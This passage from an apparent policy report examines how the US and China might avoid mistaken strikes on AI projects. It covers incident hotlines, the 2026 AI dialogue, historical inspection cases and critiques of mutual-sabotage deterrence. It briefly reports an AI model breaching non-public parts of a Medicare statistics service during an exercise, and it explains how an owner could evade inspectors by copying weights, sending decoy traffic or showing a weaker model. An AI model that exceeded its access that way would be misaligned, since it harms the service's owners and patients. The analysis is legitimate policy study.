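| Middle East war, 1967 | Hotline | About an hour for the first reply | Mostly; each side could watch the other's ships |
| NORAD false alarm, 1979 | No known use | Soviet complaint after five days | There was no prompt explanation to believe |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Diplomatic notice | Weeks ahead | The radar crews never saw it |
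| Hainan collision, 2001 | Embassy calls | About 12 hours of silence | No |
| Election interference, 2016 | Risk reduction centers | Reply time not public | No |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Hotline not used to explain | Two days | Apparently, but Pakistan wanted proof |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Defense minister refused a call | Two days for a public statement | No |
| Russian missile, 2024 | Risk reduction centers | Half an hour ahead | Apparently |

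Two days of silence is dangerous when missiles are in flight, but it matters much less when the question is about a data center and the asker probably has weeks. The slow Chinese system that Freeman describes could still produce a useful answer about an AI project if the asker set a long enough deadline.

### The US-China agreement of September 2026

On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing hadn't yet accepted. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China,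 US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the outcome when it ended. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the Chinese wording.

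| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

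"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text isn't limited to the vastly superhuman systems that MAIM's proponents mean by the term. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't. The difference is probably harmless, although an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an older model could argue that the model wasn't "super intelligence".

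The Chinese text also mentions a second channel. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, points out that the AI arrangements have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, a channel can be useful without restraining anyone's AI development. The White House wants to keep the channel modest. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

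Bessent gave the clearest description of the channel in a speech released on November 10. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The governments also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date.

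Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, where Trump spoke against global AI rules and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The main result on AI, as Bessent described it the next day, was an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would not have helped the Chinese ship that spring, since humans were involved at every stage of that error.

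Reports of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention the incident channel or make clear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November exchange. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Staff, thresholds and duties

Neither government has said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So far the Treasury and Chinese trade negotiators have held the talks. In China, AI is also a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while in Washington it is spread over several agencies. If an alert arrived at the Treasury at night, staff would have to pass it to people who could tell a rogue program from a deliberate attack, and the Norwegian notice failed at that kind of handover.

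The threshold for an alert is also undefined. The fact sheet doesn't say what counts as an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has specified what each side would tell the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Had the service been Chinese, OpenAI would probably not have considered this a serious incident, but Beijing might well have. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, and governments that rely on companies to report incidents can't alert each other until those reports arrive.

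Neither side has said what it must do after an alert, either. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one country could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The 1971 agreement also left the threshold vague, but it did commit each side to act in ways the other was less likely to misread.

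Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could slow even that. These exchanges would resemble the routine messages sent through the risk reduction centers and give both sides practice before a real emergency.

### What the expert dialogue proposed

Shortly before the September agreement, two members of an unofficial dialogue published recommendations. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019, and its work feeds into official talks. AsiaOne describes the proposals, which neither government has publicly endorsed.

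Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, because the victim of a malfunctioning system might be unable to tell an accident from an ordered attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes similar red lines that protect energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries don't use the phrase for different practices.

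Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because a government can say "this wasn't ordered, and we are looking into it" within minutes. If it had to establish the truth first, it might stay silent for two days, as India did. The sender would still need to back up the message, for example by shutting down the servers the attack was coming from, so that the victim could see the attack stop.

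Freeman's objection applies more to this hotline than to any question about a data center. Jiang worries about automated cyber exchanges that move faster than people can make decisions, and a duty officer who needs the leadership's approval to speak couldn't respond in time. Beijing and Washington would each have to authorize a few fixed messages in advance.

### Reporting an accident and questioning a project

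The channel that Bessent described would carry alerts in one direction, from the country whose model caused an incident to the country that the incident might alarm. It could prevent some mistaken strikes. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company on its own, a prompt alert from Beijing would make Washington less likely to mistake the break-in for the start of an attack and strike the project that built the model.

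The data center case is different because nothing has gone wrong there. China wouldn't think of reporting a higher power bill or a ban on publishing as an incident, so the American government would have to start the conversation. The published texts neither give it a right to ask nor oblige China to answer, though the phrase "communication channel" doesn't forbid the question. But a duty officer whose job is to receive accident reports would have no instructions for such a question, and might reasonably suspect an attempt to spy.

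The 1971 agreement let each side volunteer information or request it. The US and Chinese militaries could put a similar clause in their planned memorandum, or the two governments could adopt one through their AI dialogue. The clause would need to name the office that receives questions, set a deadline for a first reply, and allow "we won't discuss this site" as an answer, so that a refusal to reveal trade secrets wouldn't look like a lie. China would want the same right to ask about American data centers, and American companies would probably resist for the same reasons as Chinese ones.

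A government can ask its rival for clarification without any agreement in place, through an ambassador or a call between leaders. It would learn more from the answer if its analysts had already settled on indicators of whether the rival was telling the truth. Otherwise, officials who already believe the rival has a secret project can explain away any reply.

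## Inspection demands and ultimatums before a strike

A government that can't test a rival's answer from outside can demand to see the site. Inspectors can notice things that satellites miss, such as the shape of a tunnel. But inspectors both corrected a mistaken estimate and persuaded the government that held it in only one of the four cases below. An AI project would be harder to inspect than any of these sites because its owner could copy the most important evidence in under an hour.

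| Case | Suspicion | Demand | Answer | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1998–2000 | An underground reactor or plutonium plant | Access to the site | Refusal, then consent, with food aid following | Empty tunnels that didn't suit a reactor |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs | Let inspectors return, and disarm | A denial and grudging access | No stockpiles and no active nuclear program |
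| Syria, 2007 | A reactor for making plutonium | None before the strike | Denial afterwards | A reactor, nearly finished |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | A nuclear weapons program | Explain old uranium traces; agree to a deal by a deadline | A claim of sabotage; later an offer of limits and monitoring | Disputed; inspectors saw no organized weapons program |

### How an ultimatum differs from a question

A government that asks a question is free to respond to the answer as it chooses, or to ignore it. An ultimatum limits that freedom because it adds a deadline and a threat to a demand. If the deadline passes without compliance and the leader does not act, rivals may stop believing the leader's threats and voters may see weakness. The political scientist James Fearon called the domestic penalty "audience costs" in 1994.

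The penalty for backing down lowers the strike threshold. In the earlier example, striking has the lower expected loss when the probability that the project is dangerous is above 60 percent. If backing down adds a loss of 5, the threshold falls to 55 percent. In the earlier case where owners of harmless projects refuse inspection 80 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability only from 55 to about 58 percent. After the same refusal, a leader who had only asked would wait, but one who had made a threat would strike. The threat would lead to strikes on 36 harmless projects in 100 cases and raise the expected loss from 55 to 56.8.

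An ultimatum may frighten more owners into allowing inspections. If the threat cut refusals by harmless owners from 80 to 40 percent, the expected loss would fall to 46, well below the loss from waiting. An ultimatum is therefore worth issuing only if harmless owners are likely to comply, and secrecy, pride and fear of looking weak all make that less likely.

An ultimatum also makes refusal look like guilt. In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands. Serbia accepted most of them but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the investigation on Serbian soil, saying this would breach its constitution, and Austria-Hungary declared war. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped the assassins. But ministers in Vienna had wanted terms that Serbia would reject, and had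 already decided to treat a refusal as grounds for war.

### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), about 40 kilometers from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea had frozen plutonium production at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a safer type. A secret replacement for Yongbyon would have broken that agreement.

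NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists the signs that the site might be nuclear. The military crew that had built Yongbyon was digging there, and the excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor. Dams and a pipeline nearby might have been part of a cooling system. Analysts believed that North Korea was building either a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium and would need two to six years to finish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*. The Pentagon's DIA insisted that the site was nuclear, but others in the intelligence agencies disputed this, according to PRI's *Should we trust the Pentagon on North Korea?* (2013). In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones urged the government to inspect before drawing any conclusion. He had run the State Department's North Korea desk and knew that the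 country put many kinds of facilities underground.

North Korea then behaved much as a guilty state would. Its officials said the site was for storing food, but also that it had a national security purpose. In November 1998 they would not allow a visit on terms Washington could accept, and demanded $300 million for one. Each of these actions could have misled an analyst into thinking the site hid a reactor.

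The two governments reached a deal on March 16, 1999, after four rounds of talks. North Korea would allow a visit in May and more visits later to settle concerns about the site's future use. The United States would start a project to improve North Korean potato farming.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the State Department's account of a three-day visit to the site by fourteen Americans, including technical experts. The team measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex, working at its own pace and going over the same ground several times. It found tunnels that were almost all bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

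The tunnels' emptiness was weak evidence because, according to the State Department's spokesman, construction hadn't reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would have arrived. The measurements were more useful. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that the United States concluded the tunnels' size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to extracting plutonium.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the probability that a site is a secret nuclear one starts at 70 percent, and that 90 percent of secret nuclear sites and all harmless ones would still be empty at that stage. Finding the site empty would lower the probability only to 68 percent. If only 5 percent of nuclear sites but half of harmless ones had such unsuitable dimensions, the measurements alone would lower it from 70 to 19 percent.

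The experts added that North Korea could adapt the tunnels with substantial modifications, so the later visits were important. A second team went in May 2000 and found that nothing had changed.

The cost of the access is hard to determine. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the first inspection, worth about $300 million, the sum it had first demanded in cash. The State Department maintained that food aid was humanitarian and unconnected to politics. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reports that American officials linked the two when speaking anonymously. But North Korea was in a famine, and the United States had pledged 500,000 tons in 1998 anyway, so the extra cost of the inspection was probably well below $300 million. The visit came about nine months after the first news reports. Paying for access may also teach a government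 that it can profit from digging suspicious sites.

Kumchang-ri is still the clearest success of an inspection demand. The inspectors corrected the estimate, and the Clinton administration accepted their findings. But Washington had not threatened to bomb the site, so the immediate danger was the collapse of the 1994 agreement rather than a strike. The inspectors also cleared only one site, and in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant it had built elsewhere. A government could likewise clear one data center and miss a project in another.

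### Iraq

The Bush administration suspected that Saddam Hussein had kept chemical and biological weapons and restarted Iraq's nuclear program. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and the threat of invasion got inspectors back in after almost four years. Iraq declared that it had no such weapons but cooperated grudgingly and couldn't account for everything it claimed to have destroyed. The inspectors visited hundreds of sites and found no active weapons program. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program, and Hans Blix, who led the search for other weapons, said he needed months more. American officials were so sure the weapons existed that they took the failure to find them as proof of concealment. On March 17 Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, a demand that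 no inspection result could satisfy, and the war began when the time ran out. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. intelligence divide on North Korea is exposed* (2013) notes that U.S. intelligence agencies' mistaken judgments about the stockpiles had supplied a key reason for the invasion.

### Al-Kibar

In the spring of 2007 American intelligence agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside a building near the Euphrates River in eastern Syria. Analysts had suspected nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea for years, but they could not tell the building's purpose from satellite images of the finished building. The photographs showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts checked that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched the building in the satellite images.

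In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials told reporters they had high confidence that the Syrian building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a bomb. They still believed it was for weapons, since it couldn't generate electricity and was poorly suited to research.

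Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir that he couldn't justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle it. Olmert considered the reactor a danger to Israel's existence. The two leaders had much the same evidence, but Israel had more to lose from missing a real threat, so it needed less certainty to strike. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, without any prior demand or warning.

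Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. Within seven weeks of the bombing, it removed equipment, demolished the remains and buried them. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes how inspectors tested Syria's explanations. For example, Syria claimed that the site's pumps supplied a water treatment plant five kilometers away, but images showed that the connecting pipe was laid only after the bombing. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. It also regretted that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

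Stronger evidence about the suspected reactor at Deir el-Zour emerged after Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors back in. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that Assad's government had been building a reactor and a plant to make its fuel, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors also found about 73 tons of uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said such a reactor was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

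A demand for inspection might have protected Syria's reactor from attack. By August 2007 it looked finished from outside, and American officials thought Syria could start it up after weeks or months of testing. Bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material, so Syria would have had a strong reason to load the fuel before a deadline expired. At a 2008 briefing, officials could not tell reporters where the uranium would come from. If Syria had 55 tons of fuel rods in 2007, roughly a full load for a reactor of that size, delay was more dangerous than the briefing suggested.

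Syria resisted the IAEA's questions for years, which supports Olmert's fear that a demand would have led to endless diplomacy. But Syria couldn't have hidden the reactor in a week or two, and a short, private deadline would have tested whether Assad would give it up without a war. A public deadline might have made war more likely. American officials said they kept the matter secret for months after the strike so that Assad wouldn't feel pressed to retaliate.

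The analysts were already nearly certain what the building was, so an inspection could have added little information. The main benefit of a demand would have been the chance that Syria complied.

### Iran

International inspectors' serious unanswered questions about Iran in 2025 concerned its past nuclear activities. The IAEA's May 31 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for nuclear material at three undeclared places, and linked those places to an organized nuclear program that had lasted until the early 2000s. Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage. A government with no current weapons program might still avoid explaining such material, because an honest answer would mean admitting that it had lied to inspectors for twenty years.

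President Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear deal, and talks began on April 12. On June 12 the IAEA's board passed a resolution pressing Iran to cooperate. Israel attacked the next day, just after Trump's deadline and two days before the next scheduled round of talks. On June 19 Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack, and American bombers struck Iran three days later.

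Talks resumed in 2026 with Oman as mediator. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Iran offered to pause uranium enrichment, later limit it to reactor fuel, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium in the gas form that centrifuges use. After the third round, on February 26, Oman's foreign minister said that a deal was within reach. American officials thought Iran wasn't serious and complained that it wouldn't discuss its missiles. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28. On March 2, Grossi said the IAEA saw no organized program to make nuclear weapons in Iran, which bears on the dispute among American officials described earlier.

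Trump also let deadlines pass. On March 21 he threatened to attack Iran's energy plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours, then postponed the attacks twice, by 5 and 10 days, according to *Timeline* (2026) from China's state news agency, Xinhua. If a government sometimes strikes before its own deadline and sometimes lets it pass, its rival has little reason to use the time to prepare an honest answer, and may reasonably hide equipment instead.

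The strikes also made Iran harder to inspect. After June 2025 it suspended most of its cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. Davenport thinks this stockpile was probably intact but out of reach under the rubble. By February 2026, judgments of what Iran was doing at the bombed sites depended heavily on satellite images. The attacks may have delayed a weapon, but they also weakened the evidence about whether Iran wanted one. In mid-October 2026 the nuclear dispute was still unresolved, according to CFR's *Conflict With Iran*.

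### What inspectors would look for in an AI project

Inspectors at Kumchang-ri could measure a tunnel that nobody could move or quickly reshape. Some parts of an AI project are similarly fixed, but the most important parts can be moved or changed quickly.

| Evidence | What inspectors could learn | How quickly the owner could hide or move it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing the project could do | Weeks |
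| Power and cooling | How hard the building is working, and when | Minutes to cut back, but not without a visible drop |
| Records of training runs | Whether the owner is building a new model, and how large | Minutes to stop a run or delete its logs |
| Code and the finished model | What the system can do | Under an hour to copy |

A building with 100,000 AI chips might hold about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a ton, and satellite images would probably show the trucks needed to move them. A model is far easier to move. If each parameter (a number adjusted during training) is stored in two bytes, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send it to another city in about 27 minutes.

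Inspectors who arrived days after a demand might find the chips still in place but the evidence gone. The closest legal precedent for a surprise visit is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The host must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. That is quick for a chemical plant, but it would give the owner of an AI model time to copy it hundreds of times. No member used the procedure in the convention's first 25 years.

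Measuring how a site's chips communicate would be more useful than reading documents. When a company trains a large model from raw text, thousands of chips exchange data continuously. When it serves customers, small groups of chips work separately and send their answers out over the internet. Inspectors could record the volume and direction of this traffic without reading its contents, which would protect the owner's secrets.

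Newer training methods make this test less reliable. A model may practice on problems and learn from its own attempts, so for much of the run the chips are generating text, as they would for customers. The inspectors would then have to take measurements for days or weeks to check whether the text was leaving the building. An owner who knew about the test could also send out meaningless traffic.

Even with a full record of the training run, inspectors would not know what the system can do. They would have to test the model itself, and the owner could show them a weaker one. To prevent this, inspectors would need to confirm that the model they are testing came from the recorded run, for instance by repeating a randomly chosen part of the run and comparing the results. That requires access to code and data that even an innocent owner has good reason to refuse.

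### What existing verification proposals offer

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND paper on verifying international AI agreements, describe six layers of checks that could protect such secrets. One is security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that governments can often make up for missing technology with more access, for example by placing inspectors in data centers.

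Both papers are about checking compliance with an existing agreement between governments. A leader who suspects a rival during a crisis has no devices on the rival's chips. Installing them then would take far longer than copying a model, so the devices could protect against a mistaken strike only if both sides installed them while relations were calm.

No international body has the authority to inspect an AI project. The IAEA could ask to visit the Syrian site because Syria had signed a nuclear safeguards agreement, and it could reject Syria's claim that military sites were exempt. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to visit data centers. The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market, but the EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses. The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025 reviews research but has no power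 to inspect sites.

The visits to Kumchang-ri didn't need such a body, because two governments that distrusted each other negotiated access to one site. A similar deal for a data center would have to take less than nine months. Washington could ask Beijing for an immediate, temporary promise to leave the chips where they were and preserve the training logs, and then negotiate the visit. Inspectors would count the chips, measure traffic for several weeks and return later, since a dangerous training run could start at a previously harmless data center the day after they leave.

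China would want something in exchange for an inspection, perhaps licenses to buy American chips or a visit to an American data center. Chips would be an awkward concession because they would strengthen the project under suspicion. A visit would avoid that problem and let Beijing check its own estimates of American projects.

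## Proposals and war games about strikes on AI projects

The writers who proposed deterrence by sabotage knew that an attacker might pick the wrong target, and they suggested ways to prevent it. Critics think most of these safeguards depend on information an outsider won't have. Researchers have also run war games in which people or language models face a rival's AI breakthrough or a military crisis, and the results give some idea of how much checking a government would do.

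### Safeguards in the MAIM proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a standoff based on the threat of sabotage could be stable if governments take five kinds of measures to maintain it.

| Measure | What it involves | Effect on mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated escalation ladder | Governments make clear to each other the steps they might take, from spying to bombing | The victim of a limited cyberattack is less likely to take it for the start of a war |
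| Mutual observation | Spying, plus agreed transparency in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed planes over one another's territory | The estimate becomes more accurate |
| Inspection | Governments use the threat of sabotage to demand access; later, AI systems might check code on site and report only whether the owner is building a destabilizing model | The attacker can spare data centers that only serve customers |
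| Remote siting | Companies build large data centers far from cities | Fewer people die in an attack |
| No fortification | Governments agree not to bury or harden data centers | One source of alarming rumors disappears |

Only observation and inspection would improve the estimate. Putting data centers far from cities would save lives, but it could also make a mistaken strike more likely. In the earlier example, attacking a harmless project causes a loss of 50 on top of the loss from retaliation. If remote locations cut that 50 to 30, the strike threshold would fall from 60 to 50 percent.

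The stated ladder conflicts with the proposal's call for states to develop more covert cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack. But they also point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage, and a victim that doesn't notice an attack can't take it as a warning. A company whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may also suspect sabotage, and its government could then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

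The proposal also doesn't define precisely what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They don't think a precise line is essential. American generals, for example, have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

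That comparison works less well for AI. Hackers who shut down a power grid know what they are doing, but a company that uses AI for more and more of its research may not know that a foreign government thinks it is close to a line. A vague line can still discourage a deliberate bid for dominance, but it does little to help harmless projects stay clear of it. Solving this problem takes talks rather than more study of the rival, because only governments can say what they will tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja want continuing talks for this purpose. They add that if all other communication fails, an early act of sabotage can itself show the rival that it has crossed a line. If the sabotage is a mistake, however, this signal comes too late to prevent it.

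### Four problems of observation

The most detailed criticism of MAIM on this point is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that the United States and China would often misjudge each other's progress, for four reasons.

**Visible signs are poor measures of AI progress.** Governments can watch chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Governments can also easily overestimate a rival's progress. In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips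 are for a national cloud computing service.

Better analysis would help here, because an analyst who had considered a cloud service as a possible explanation could look for signs of one. Asking Beijing would also help, because the opening of the service would confirm the answer. Neither would reveal a new algorithm that its inventors kept secret.

A laboratory could make a breakthrough before a rival understood what was happening. A government that suspects a breakthrough must either wait for better information or attack at once, and each side knows that the other faces the same choice. Arnold fears a spiral in which each attacks because it expects to be attacked.

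Taking more time is the natural remedy, and the objection to it is that there isn't any. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. If those projections are right, there is time for a two-week review. If it takes days, the only useful checks are those that governments set up beforehand, such as agreed indicators or an open line to the rival.

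Development is spread over many places, with at least a dozen American laboratories building advanced models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though they are more transparent in that they often publish their models. Having so many sites mainly leads agencies to miss threats, since an agency can't mistake a project for a threat if it doesn't know the project exists. Collecting more evidence over a longer period would help, but a government can't ask its rival about a site it hasn't discovered.

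**Spying can itself provoke a conflict.** An agency with enough access to monitor a project can also steal its secrets, so the rival may not believe that the spies were only checking on the project. Each side also has a reason to spread false reports that understate its progress, to avoid sabotage. An analyst who discovers one deception may distrust honest evidence that a project is modest. Better analysis and more time do little about this problem, but questions to the rival and agreed inspections could replace some of the spying.

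### Would sabotage work, and would anyone believe the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They list seven conditions that kept the nuclear standoff stable: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker, weapons that survive a first strike, retaliation that reliably succeeds, weapons that don't escape their owners' control, and a shared understanding of all this. In their view, MAIM fails the conditions on the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and the other three are doubtful.

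Hendrycks and Khoja think this applies the wrong standard. MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliating afterwards, so the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody would ever learn who did it. That is a fair answer about deterrence, but the victim still has to decide whom to blame. Careful forensic work and more time could reduce the risk of blaming the wrong state. Asking the suspect probably wouldn't, since a bare denial proves nothing.

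Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would carry out their threats. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous. Fear of retaliation weakens MAIM as deterrence, but it also makes mistaken strikes less likely, since a government needs to be surer before it acts.

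One alternative they discuss, without endorsing it, would make mistaken strikes more likely. The United States could harden its data centers, promise massive retaliation, and deliberately make it hard for China to judge how advanced American AI was. China would then have worse evidence and more reason to fear advances it couldn't see.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to force the rival to let inspectors in, but a believable threat needs a red line that the threatening government can monitor, which it can't do until the inspectors are in. Abecassis sees only one solution, which is for governments to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI. He calls this blackmail and says states would resist it.

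A bargain opened the tunnels at Kumchang-ri without any threat to bomb them. This suggests that taking time and making an offer can be a safer way to settle suspicions that analysis can't resolve.

Abecassis also argues that sabotage would only slow a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Analysts can study how well an attack would work, and their findings affect the strike threshold. In the earlier example, a physical strike had a 50 percent chance of stopping a real threat. If the true figure is 20 percent, the threshold rises from 60 to about 86 percent.

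His remedy is a red line much earlier in development, such as a limit on advanced chip factories or on how much computing power one place may hold. Inspectors could check such a limit far more easily than whether AI systems are doing research by themselves, so a government would make fewer factual errors. But many commercial data centers would cross the line without being dangerous. A government that enforced it with bombs could destroy a harmless project even if its information about the chips was correct.

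### The RAND critics

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state could attack too early because of poor intelligence about a rival's progress. They also doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence makes conflict more likely, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. But they also expect sabotage to become more accepted and easier for governments to justify. Governments that expect less blame for an attack have a lower threshold for striking, so a wrong estimate would more often be enough to trigger one.

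Better analysis and a delay would help prevent premature attacks, but they wouldn't address the doubt about deterrence, which concerns what the rival stands to gain.

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient so that the country could withstand a crisis. A country that can live with a rival's lead has less reason to attack on weak evidence. In the earlier example, if resilience reduced the loss caused by a missed threat from 100 to 60, the strike threshold would rise from 60 to 75 percent.

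Resilience could conflict with MAIM's rule against fortification. If China moved a data center underground, MAIM's proponents would treat the move as a possible bid for dominance, while an advocate of resilience might call it prudent. An analyst couldn't tell which it was from a satellite image. Asking Beijing would be more useful than further study, especially if both governments had already agreed which kinds of protection they would accept.

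### The CNAS recommendations and the reply from China

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, recommends that the United States find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also wants officials to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, the circumstances in which Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI and the means it might use. Its other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

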